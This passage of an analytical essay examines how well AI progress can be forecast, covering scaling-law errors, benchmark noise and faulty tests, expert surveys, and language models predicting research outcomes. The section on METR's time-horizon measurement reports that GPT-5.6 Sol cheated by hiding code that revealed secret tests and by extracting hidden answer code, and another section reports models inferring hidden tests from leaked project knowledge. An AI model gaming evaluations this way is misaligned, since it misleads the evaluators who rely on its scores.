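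OpenAI extrapolated much further, but from a much wider range. Its small runs began at about one ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute and spanned about six powers of ten, and the forecast covered four more. Lourie and colleagues fitted their formula to runs that spanned less than two powers of ten.

### An error that survived abundant feedback

A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute, C, must choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, so the amount of text grows as C^0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both grow as C^0.50. With 1,000 times more compute, a laboratory following Kaplan's rule would train a model 155 times larger on 6.5 times more text, while one following Hoffmann's would increase both about 32 times.

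The exponent follows from the loss formula. With compute fixed, a larger model leaves less text, so one penalty falls and the other rises. Minimising their sum gives

best p ∝ C^(k/(i + k)),

which is C^0.51 with the constants above. Hoffmann's original constants gave 0.46, and Epoch AI's reanalysis moved the exponent closer to the one he had recommended.

Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and of several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own rule by training Chinchilla, a model with about 70 billion parameters that outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. Developers then moved towards smaller models trained on more text. For about two years, laboratories had used large amounts of compute inefficiently, even though they could measure loss as often as they liked.

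Two groups explained the error in 2024. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) first copied Kaplan's method, then corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. Kaplan's own exponent was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size. On one of Porian and colleagues' two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

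| Correction (each added to those above it) | Exponent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.835 |
| Count the calculations in the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and one other setting for each model size | 0.497 |

The warm-up is the opening phase of training, when the software gradually raises the learning rate. Kaplan had made it equally long for every model, so small models had to train on more text than they otherwise needed to get through it. This made the best amount of text look too large at low compute, so that amount appeared to grow too slowly as compute increased.

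Pearce and Song attribute most of the difference between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results to how Kaplan counted parameters. He left out the embedding layers, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of small models but a negligible share of big ones. When Pearce and Song generated artificial results from Hoffmann's formula, restricted them to small models and counted parameters as Kaplan had, they obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

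The two groups disagree about how much each mistake contributed, but both trace the problem to small models. The calculations that Kaplan left out of his count were about 10 per cent of the total in the larger models Porian and colleagues trained, but about 90 per cent in the smallest. More observations of small models would not have helped, because these models differed systematically from the ones researchers went on to build, which made the environment "wicked" in Hogarth's terms.

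The mistake was also hard to see in the loss of any one large model. If the model in the first row of the table of predicted losses had twice the parameters and half the text, the formula predicts that its loss would rise only from 2.53 to 2.56. To notice the difference, a laboratory would have had to train a second, smaller model on more text at the same cost, and few had a reason to do so while they believed Kaplan's rule. Their models kept improving as compute grew, which could easily have looked like confirmation of the rule. The feedback was censored in the same way as the admissions officer's, since nobody saw how the rejected option would have turned out.

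Kaplan's error was in a calculation, so it counts against formulas at least as much as against intuition. But others later tested an expert hunch about the cause of the error, and the hunch was apparently wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues, who corrected Kaplan's rule, suspected that Kaplan had gone wrong by not matching the learning rate schedule to the length of each run. When Porian and colleagues matched the two, the exponent moved only from 0.602 to 0.571, and they reached 0.497 without doing so. Pearce and Song also found that the change mattered little.

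Kaplan's form of the loss formula can also extrapolate poorly. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs that all had the same ratio of text to parameters, then tested them on other ratios. Kaplan's formula had an average R² of 0.50 on the new ratios, and Hoffmann's had 0.78. Both are far below the values above 0.99 that researchers report when their runs cover many combinations of text and parameters.

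### Whether people can do it without the curve

OpenAI's forecast shows that a curve fitted to small runs can predict the loss of a much larger one. People chose the small runs, included a floor on the loss and decided to trust the extrapolation, but OpenAI did not publish what its staff would have guessed without the curve. A researcher who has watched hundreds of runs may have learned to recognise a healthy one at a glance, but she would need a record of her predictions to show it.

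Zhao and colleagues studied a closely related skill, judging a training run from its beginning. Researchers often do this to stop runs that look unpromising, and the team asked whether language models can do it too. They collected 682 real training runs and showed each forecaster the first 20 per cent of a run, along with its settings, a description and some of its code. The forecaster predicted eight later points on the curve.

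Each forecaster's skill score is 0 if its typical error is the same as that of repeating the last observed value, and 1 if its forecasts are perfect. A score of 0.70 therefore means that its typical error was about 30 per cent as large as that of repeating the last value.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning (further training, here on examples) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
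| Reinforcement learning (training with rewards) | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by individual users, with sparse records | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On pretraining runs, the best language model barely beat a program given only the numbers, so the curve itself held most of the information needed for the prediction. Reinforcement learning runs were much harder to predict, because rewards are noisy and often hover around the same value. Models that predicted one kind of run well did not always predict another well. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.65 on fine-tuning and −0.15 on reinforcement learning, where repeating the last value would have been more accurate. This resembles the fractionated expertise that Kahneman and Klein describe in people.

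The sparse records account for much of the poor result on users' runs. Even the best curve fitted in hindsight leaves some error, and that error is larger on users' runs than on the well-kept curves. Zhao and colleagues reproduced 95 per cent of this gap by thinning the well-kept curves from 59 measurements per window to 7, to match users' runs, and adding comparable noise.

The strongest models could also predict the effect of a code change that the loss curves did not show. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 models, some with a change to the code that took effect only after the first 20 per cent of training. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run with the lower loss at the time of the prediction was right in 46 per cent of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change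 would raise the loss by 0.098 nats, and the actual increase was 0.116.

The strongest models were better at explaining finished curves than at predicting new ones. When shown two completed curves and two sets of settings, they matched curves to settings correctly 82 to 86 per cent of the time. When Zhao and colleagues derived the same matches from the models' forecasts, the results were close to chance. A researcher who can always explain a run afterwards may also be poor at predicting one.

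The forecasts were useful for deciding which pretraining runs to continue. In two groups of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol picked one run from each set, and the gap between that run's final loss and the best final loss was, on average, within 1 per cent of the set's range. To do as well, keeping the current leaders would have needed about 50 per cent more compute in one group and 75 per cent more in the other. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, choosing runs by its forecasts was no better than keeping the leaders. No forecaster could reliably spot a run that was about to fail. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, every general method caught fewer than half the failures in advance.

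Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a forecaster can learn from outcomes. They trained a small language model on fewer than a thousand past runs, and it matched Claude Opus 5 at forecasting loss curves. On reinforcement learning, a larger version's skill fell from −0.08 when trained on 918 runs to −0.64 when trained on 8,727. This might mean that rewards follow no pattern that carries over from one project to another. But many of the added runs were pretraining runs, which may have taught the model patterns that don't apply to reinforcement learning, and a later version had a skill of 0.22 on a different set of reinforcement learning runs.

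The comparison included curve-fitting programs, general forecasting models, predictors trained on past runs, and both open-weight and closed language models, but no people. It therefore cannot show whether an experienced researcher would beat the curve-fitting program's 0.66 on pretraining runs or fall well short of it. Researchers could test this by writing down the final loss they expect from each of a hundred small runs before starting them, then comparing their errors with those of a formula fitted to earlier runs. With eight processors and models of 4 million parameters, they would have the results within a day.

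## Capabilities: benchmark scores as noisy and disputed feedback

A researcher who predicted each new model's score on a coding benchmark would learn less from the results than she would from predicting a hundred final losses. Chance can move a score by several points when the benchmark has few problems, and the tests that mark the answers can be wrong. The score may also be only weakly related to anything she could observe beforehand, including the model's loss. A longer benchmark would reduce the effect of chance, and better tests would fix the marking, but a weak relation would still limit how accurately anyone could predict the score.

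### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving any problem of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains n such problems, each marked 1 or 0. The mark differs from its average, p, by 1 − p when the model succeeds and by p when it fails, so its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

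standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a set of 43 exceptionally hard mathematics problems. If a model had an even chance of solving each one, its score would have a standard error of 7.6 points, or 7.8 on the 41 unpublished problems that Epoch AI normally uses for scoring. The other rows of the table use the number of problems in GPQA Diamond, a science test, and in the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a coding test.

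| Problems | Model's true success rate | Standard error | Range of scores in 95 per cent of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 50% | 7.6 points | 35 to 65% |
| 198 | 96% | 1.4 points | 93 to 99% |
| 731 | 70% | 1.7 points | 67 to 73% |

The margin of error is small near the top of the scale, but so are the differences between models. A model that scores 96 per cent on 198 questions gets about 8 wrong. One that gets 6 wrong scores only a point higher, and that difference could easily be luck.

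On the 43-problem test, an improvement from 50 to 60 per cent is only 1.3 times the standard error. By contrast, making a model and its training text ten times larger lowered the loss by more than 60 times the variation between random seeds. A forecaster who expects 50 per cent when the true rate is 60 needs about 190 problems for an 80 per cent chance of finding out she was wrong.

Comparisons between models can be more precise, because the models are tested on the same problems. Suppose one model solves 21 of the 43 and another solves 25, a gap of 9 percentage points. If their successes were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 11 points. If the second model solved every problem the first did plus four more, the standard error would be about 4 points.

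The formula covers only the chance variation in which problems are on the test. Retraining the model with another random seed or rewording the prompt could also change its score, and the variances add. If scores had a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds and 4 across prompts, the standard error on 43 problems would rise from 7.6 to 9.1 points. Adding more problems could not bring it below 5 points.

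A test's format may also affect the apparent trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares results from two research groups that used the same test of common sense, though one group's version had fewer answer choices. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly in one group's results but rose and fell in the other's. The groups' models also differed, so the format may not be the whole explanation.

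### When the marking is wrong

SWE-bench Verified uses programming problems from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code and must write a fix without seeing the tests. It succeeds only if every test passes. OpenAI built this version in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500 that seemed sound.

The best score later rose by only six points in six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems were at fault. It ran its o3 model 64 times on each problem, and at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct fix did not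 need. One test, for example, looked for a function called get_annotation, which the problem description did not mention. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

These percentages apply only to the 138 problems that were difficult for o3. But 59.4 per cent of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84 per cent, so the slow progress near 80 per cent did not show that models had stopped improving.

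Other evidence suggested that scores were too high. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the description, for some problems, evidently because the models had seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning showed that it had used knowledge of the project's later release notes to work out what the hidden tests required. A forecaster who predicted a high score could therefore have been right because the answers had leaked.

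OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect for two groups to review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter passed, some of which could also be broken.

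The two reviews disagreed most about lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1 per cent. Lenient tests matter because they raise scores instead of lowering them, as overly strict tests do. The best model's score of 80.3 per cent means it passed 587 tasks. By the agents' count only 531 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

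This could change whether the researcher's forecast of 70 per cent counts as accurate. Suppose her model passes 512 of the 731 tasks, as she predicted, and 100 of those passes are on tasks the engineers called broken. It then passes 412 of the remaining 482 tasks, or 85 per cent. Her forecast was right for the published score but 15 points too low for the sound tasks.

Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, but a similar share were faulty. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June Epoch AI had corrected 135 and removed 12, a total of 42 per cent of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which repeats Epoch AI's announcements, says the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same.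 The corrections could therefore have made an accurate prediction of a model's score wrong without affecting a prediction of which model would come first.

### Three results from the same runs

Researchers can also disagree about whether a model succeeded, even when the tests work as intended. METR (2026), a non-profit research institute, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate this, METR gives models software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to their successes and failures.

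GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some intermediate submissions, it hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
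| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

A forecast of 60 hours would be wrong by the standard method, whose interval excludes 60. It would be close to the estimate if METR discarded the attempts, and far too low if METR counted them as successes. More runs would narrow the intervals but would not settle which rule is right.

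Each rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating has a defect. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that it could. Discarding them avoids both assumptions but left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Cheating is also a behavioural tendency, so a change in a model's behaviour can change its measured capability. METR believes that the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat.

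METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. That is a reasonable way to treat a bad measurement, but it gives no independent test to a forecaster who relies on the same trend. She would be judging the result by what she expected instead of using it to check her forecast.

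### Whether loss predicts capability

Even if the benchmark is long and its marking is sound and undisputed, the researcher can forecast scores well only if something she knows in advance determines them. Loss is the obvious candidate, since she can predict it from a model's size and training text.

In their 2025 paper, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks on which another group had tested models of different sizes. They looked for tasks where performance followed a simple curve,

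performance = a × exp(c × loss) + b,

where a, b and c are constants fitted to the results. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably in this way. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to extrapolate or showed no trend at all.

The choice of text for measuring loss also affected the results. Each model was trained on one of two collections of text, C4 or RedPajama. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on RedPajama seemed to do better for a given loss at CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on computer code, models trained on C4 seemed to do better. There is no agreed rule for choosing the text, so a forecaster could have reached either conclusion about which collection was better.

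The 39 per cent figure may make capabilities look less predictable than they are, because some tasks with no visible trend may just have noisy scores. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one group's models had too narrow a range of losses to show a trend, but a trend appeared across the other group's wider range. The 46 tasks are also not a random sample of what people want models to do. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may make such forecasts more reliable.

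Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, reached a more hopeful result. They took more than 6,000 snapshots of models during training and compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to test questions. The two followed a regular curve:

task loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on the text and the task, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing a model's size, its training settings or even its architecture hardly moved the curve, but changing the training text moved it a great deal. The table compares models of about 420 million parameters from two quite different architectures, each after about 8 billion tokens of training.

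| Architecture | Training text | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 |

With the same training text, the architectures differed by at most 0.16 on the correct answers. Changing the text made a difference of at least 0.64. The models trained on a version of The Pile without copyrighted material had lower loss on general text but did worse on the tasks, so ranking all four models by general loss would have put the worse performers first.

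In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues drew on this work to claim that models with the same loss on the same data have the same capabilities, even when those capabilities are hard to predict. That goes somewhat further than the evidence, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers, not how often models chose them. The probability a model assigns to the right answer can rise while staying below that of a wrong one. Mamba, for example, never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a science test, although its loss on the correct answers followed the curve.

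The claim, even if true, is compatible with the 28 irregular tasks. If two models with equal loss perform alike, a researcher who has tested one can predict how the other will perform. But a new flagship model usually has a lower loss than any model she has tested, so she has to extrapolate, and on many tasks the trend has not been smooth enough for that.

A better cue than average loss might make benchmark scores easier to predict. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, found that publicly available models with similar loss could have quite different benchmark scores. They suspected that some tokens reveal more about a capability than others, so they trained a program to give each token in 550 test examples its own weight. The weighted loss predicted scores on six benchmarks with a mean squared error of about 0.001, or a typical error of roughly 3 percentage points.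 For their own two series of models, however, they set the weights using early snapshots from both, so they were not forecasting entirely new models. Their result still suggests that benchmark scores seem unpredictable partly because averaging loss over all tokens hides useful cues.

### What a given amount of compute can achieve

A laboratory may find it easier to predict the highest score models can reach than the score one model will get. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a limit that 98 per cent of models score below, and drew an S-shaped curve through these limits. For models pretrained with 10²⁴ calculations, the limit was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on hard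 mathematics problems.

They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. The curve was less accurate on instruction following and least accurate on mathematics, where new models kept scoring above it.

This is evidence of regularity, but the test was fairly easy. Each new period was only three months long, and Zhang and colleagues checked the curve only at amounts of compute already covered by the earlier models. A flat limit that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curve. A model can also fall far below the limit without counting against it, so the researcher cannot use the curve to predict whether her own model will score 70 per cent or 40.

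The mathematics results show how quickly knowledge about models can go out of date. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the limit in mathematics for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 per cent at the earliest date in their data to 94 per cent at the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Developers had found better ways to train models of the same size, so someone who had learned from early models how size relates to mathematical ability would have had to learn it again.

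### How expert forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts about AI progress. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives their forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

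The direction of the experts' error is clear, but 15 problems are too few to show how far they misjudged ability. A score of 33 per cent means 5 problems solved, and the 95 per cent interval for the model's true success rate runs from roughly 15 to 58 per cent. A model with a true rate of 14 per cent would solve 5 or more about one time in twenty. The best score on a benchmark is also the highest of many models' scores, so it tends to overstate the true success rate of the model that achieved it. The experts were still wrong about the published score, which was what they had to predict.

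Experts did better in another survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. It was fairly close on SWE-bench Verified and on OSWorld, a test of computer use, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Based on the reasons respondents gave, the assessment suggests that they underestimated Cybench scores partly because they didn't extrapolate from existing scores. They considered how hard the benchmark seemed, which may have been an easier question to answer.

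Even these results are not entirely secure. After the assessment appeared, a correction raised the best OSWorld score from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent. Reviewers also later found serious faults in the versions of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified that the forecasts covered. The forecasters may have been good at predicting benchmark scores, which is a useful skill but not quite the same as predicting what models can do.

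### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also misjudge a capability they use every day. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI tools allowed for only some tasks. Willison, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, quotes the main result that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Dubach adds that the trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, and that the developers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster.

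The developers had plenty of experience, but a developer who finishes a task with AI in two hours never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. METR could estimate this only because it randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI and compared the average times. The result is evidence against trusting the developers' impressions, though it comes from a small group using tools that are now old.

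METR's estimate of the effect has since changed. METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, but many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models probably do speed developers up, and by more than the raw data suggest, because some developers also held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. The missing developers and tasks are another case of censored feedback, which now affects the researchers who were trying to correct the developers' impressions.

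The developers may still have some skill at telling which tasks AI will help with, even if they are poor at judging how much time it saves them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the later data and estimated that AI made work 6 per cent faster overall, and 12 per cent faster on tasks that developers had predicted, before the random assignment, would be substantially shorter with AI. Both figures are uncertain because of the missing tasks. Many developers also now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task a less useful measure of their speed.

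## Tests of whether researchers can tell in advance which method will work

AI researchers usually have more ideas for improving a model than they can test, so they have to guess which ones will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, measured how good these guesses are. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, summarised each method without its results, and asked forecasters which had done better, meaning which had outperformed the other on most of the paper's benchmarks. One pair consisted of two techniques for jailbreaking a language model, which means getting it to ignore its safety rules.

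### Twenty-five experts and 45 pairs

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and assigned five to each of five topics. The specialists had written 18.6 papers on average, and 68 per cent had published on the topic they judged. Each read 6 to 12 pairs, spent about nine minutes on each pair, and gave a choice and a reason. Wen and colleagues dropped three judgements by people who had already read about both methods, which left 222 judgements on 45 pairs.

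A majority of the experts chose the better method in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, about the same as tossing a coin. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raised the score to 27 pairs, or 60.0 per cent. That is not evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues picked the best experts after marking their answers. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs on each topic, the luckiest would get 6.2 right on average, or 69 per cent.

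With 45 pairs, the 95 per cent interval for the majority vote's true success rate runs from about 35 to 63 per cent. Five experts who were each right 57 per cent of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would be right about 63 per cent of the time by majority vote. So the experts may have had a little skill that the test was too small to detect.

Wen and colleagues also report that the experts' individual answers matched the majority's 75.1 per cent of the time, which is similar to the agreement among reviewers at a large AI conference. But five people who answered by tossing coins would match their own majority about 69 per cent of the time on average, because each person's vote helps to decide the majority.

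| Split of the five votes | Ways it can happen | Share of voters in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 10 | 80% |
| 3 to 2 | 20 | 60% |

Average agreement is therefore (2 × 100 + 10 × 80 + 20 × 60) / 32 = 68.75 per cent. The experts' agreement was only about six points higher, but that is 3.5 standard errors over 45 pairs, so they probably responded to some of the same cues. Those cues did not help them much, since the majority was wrong about half the time.

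The experts may have used mathematical complexity as one of their cues. When Wen and colleagues selected pairs in which the more complex method had lost, the experts often chose that method anyway. This doesn't show that complexity is a bad cue in general, because the selection left out every pair in which the more complex method won.

### A learner with 6,000 outcomes

The experts could have done better only if the descriptions contained some indication of which method would win, and a second experiment suggests that they did. Wen and colleagues gave the task to OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, along with a program that searched for relevant earlier papers. They then fine-tuned the model on 6,000 older pairs, telling it only which method had won, and tested it on pairs that each included at least one method published after the model's original training data ended.

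| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with search | 45 | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with search, before fine-tuning | 1,585 | about 52% |
| GPT-4.1 with search, after fine-tuning | 1,585 | 77.0% |

The models were also scored more strictly than the experts. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order reversed, and got credit only if it chose the right method both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score about 25 per cent, and one that guessed once per pair and kept its answer would score about 50. A score of 52 per cent under this rule could therefore reflect some skill, although Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing.

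The fine-tuned model's score of 77 per cent shows that the descriptions contained usable cues, because practice on old pairs cannot improve forecasts about new ones unless the same cues matter in both. In the terms of the lens model, the task's predictability was well above zero. Feedback might therefore have helped the experts, though it could not help stock pickers. The model was trained on thousands of labelled outcomes, and the experts had received no comparable feedback.

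Labelled outcomes alone were not enough, however. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, improved only from 45.0 to 53.7 per cent after training on the same 6,000 pairs. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because it reasoned less well and knew too little about recent AI research.

GPT-4.1 also scored only 48 per cent when the researchers trained it to write out its reasoning before answering. They trained it on its own earlier explanations that had led to correct answers, but many of these were probably unsound. The cues were evidently easier to learn from results than from explanations. Similarly, the neonatal nurses whom Kahneman and Klein describe had learned to recognise infections before they could explain how they did it.

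A person would need about 900 hours, or roughly half a working year, to work through 6,000 pairs at nine minutes each. Researchers could test whether people learn the same cues by giving volunteers a few hundred pairs and showing them the answer after each guess. The volunteers may well not learn them, because Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that people learn well from being shown only the right answers.

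### Weak points in the comparison

The evidence that the system beat the experts is weaker than the evidence that usable cues exist. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and its 95 per cent interval, about 50 to 77 per cent, overlaps with the experts'. Overlap alone does not settle whether the system was better, because both judged the same pairs and the answer depends on how often they were right on the same ones. If the system was right on every pair the experts got right and on seven others, a result this one-sided would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. If their successes were unrelated, they would have differed on about 23 pairs, and a gap of seven or more would occur by chance about one time in five.

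The 45 pairs were probably harder than most. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset, and the system scored 13 points lower on them than on the full test set. Comparing the experts' 48.9 per cent with the system's 77 per cent on the full set would therefore be unfair to the experts.

A more serious problem is that published results are biased towards the authors' own methods. Authors usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and they are less likely to publish if it performs worse. Wen and colleagues took both methods in each pair from the same paper, so a learner could do well by recognising which one the authors had invented. Someone choosing between two untested ideas could not use that cue.

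Wen and colleagues looked for such shortcuts. The system's accuracy did not depend much on whether the newer method had won, or on whether they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing method. They also had a language model suggest possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3 per cent of the time when the winner had the suspicious feature and 68.5 per cent when it did not. It therefore relied on such features to some extent but was usually right without them.

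Unpublished ideas are a better test because nobody has selected them for success. Wen and colleagues tested the system on 33 pairs, each with an unpublished idea and an existing method, and it picked the better one in 21 (63.6 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 47 to 78 per cent, which includes 50 per cent, so the result could be luck. Always choosing the existing method would also have scored above 50 per cent if most of the new ideas failed.

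### A larger set of pairs

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found the same improvement from training on a separate set of 11,488 pairs. Their work also appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*. They took methods from public leaderboards, which list the scores that different papers report on one benchmark. Many pairs therefore compare one team's favoured method with another's, which reduces the advantage that authors give their own work. However, the teams may have used different settings and amounts of computing power.

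Under the same strict scoring rule, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters scored 20 per cent before fine-tuning and 77.1 per cent after. GPT-5 scored 61.1 per cent without special training. The fine-tuned model was right on 71 per cent of pairs where the methods' scores were fairly close and on about 85 per cent of pairs with larger gaps.

The test was easier than forecasting in one respect. Mule and colleagues kept the test methods separate from the training methods, but drew both from the same leaderboards and years. The model could have learned which families of methods did well on a particular benchmark, and that knowledge would be less useful for judging a new kind of method.

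The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 45.7 per cent on 705 pairs from papers published in 2024 or later in other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry. GPT-5 scored 46.0 per cent. On the main test, the fine-tuned models gave the same answer in both orders for more than 85 per cent of pairs. If this model was as consistent in the new fields, guessing would have scored about 43 per cent, so little of its skill carried over.

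Mule and colleagues' best model did better on other questions about AI. Without further training, it scored 67.5 per cent on a test set provided by Wen and colleagues. Mule and colleagues report that the set has 1,750 pairs, although the conference page for *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* still gives 1,585. This pattern fits what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, which is skill at some tasks in a field but not others.

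Choosing between methods may also be easier than predicting whether anyone will succeed. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scientific advances that came after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 chose the right technical approach from a list of options 79 per cent of the time, but correctly predicted whether an advance would happen by a certain date only 49 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 53 per cent on the first task and 52 per cent on the second, where always answering no would have scored 57 per cent.

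Experts also find it hard to predict results in other sciences. On *SciPredict*, a set of 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, human experts answered about 20 per cent correctly and language models 14 to 26 per cent.

### Whether records of past experiments help

Researchers often need to know how much a change will help, as well as which of two changes is better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to predict the score after each of 269 changes to programs for eight data-science competitions. The models received the task, the current program and its score, and the proposed change, but no records of earlier experiments.

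Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted 82 per cent of the time whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 (a correlation of 0.70) with the actual changes in score. A model had proposed half of the changes specifically to lower the score, so good changes were probably easier to tell from bad ones than if all had been meant to help. Accuracy also varied widely by task, with GPT-6 Astra's R² at 0.81 on one competition and 0.02 on another.

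Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large effects. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But any sensible but uncertain forecaster will show this pattern, because many of the largest improvements could not have been fully foreseen. It is fairer to check how much scores improved, on average, when the model predicted a large improvement. For Opus 5.5, the slope of predictions on outcomes was 0.61, so the slope of outcomes on predictions was the squared correlation divided by that slope, 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.80. When it predicted an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8, so its forecasts were slightly too large. The same calculation gives 0.6 to 0.7 for the other four models.

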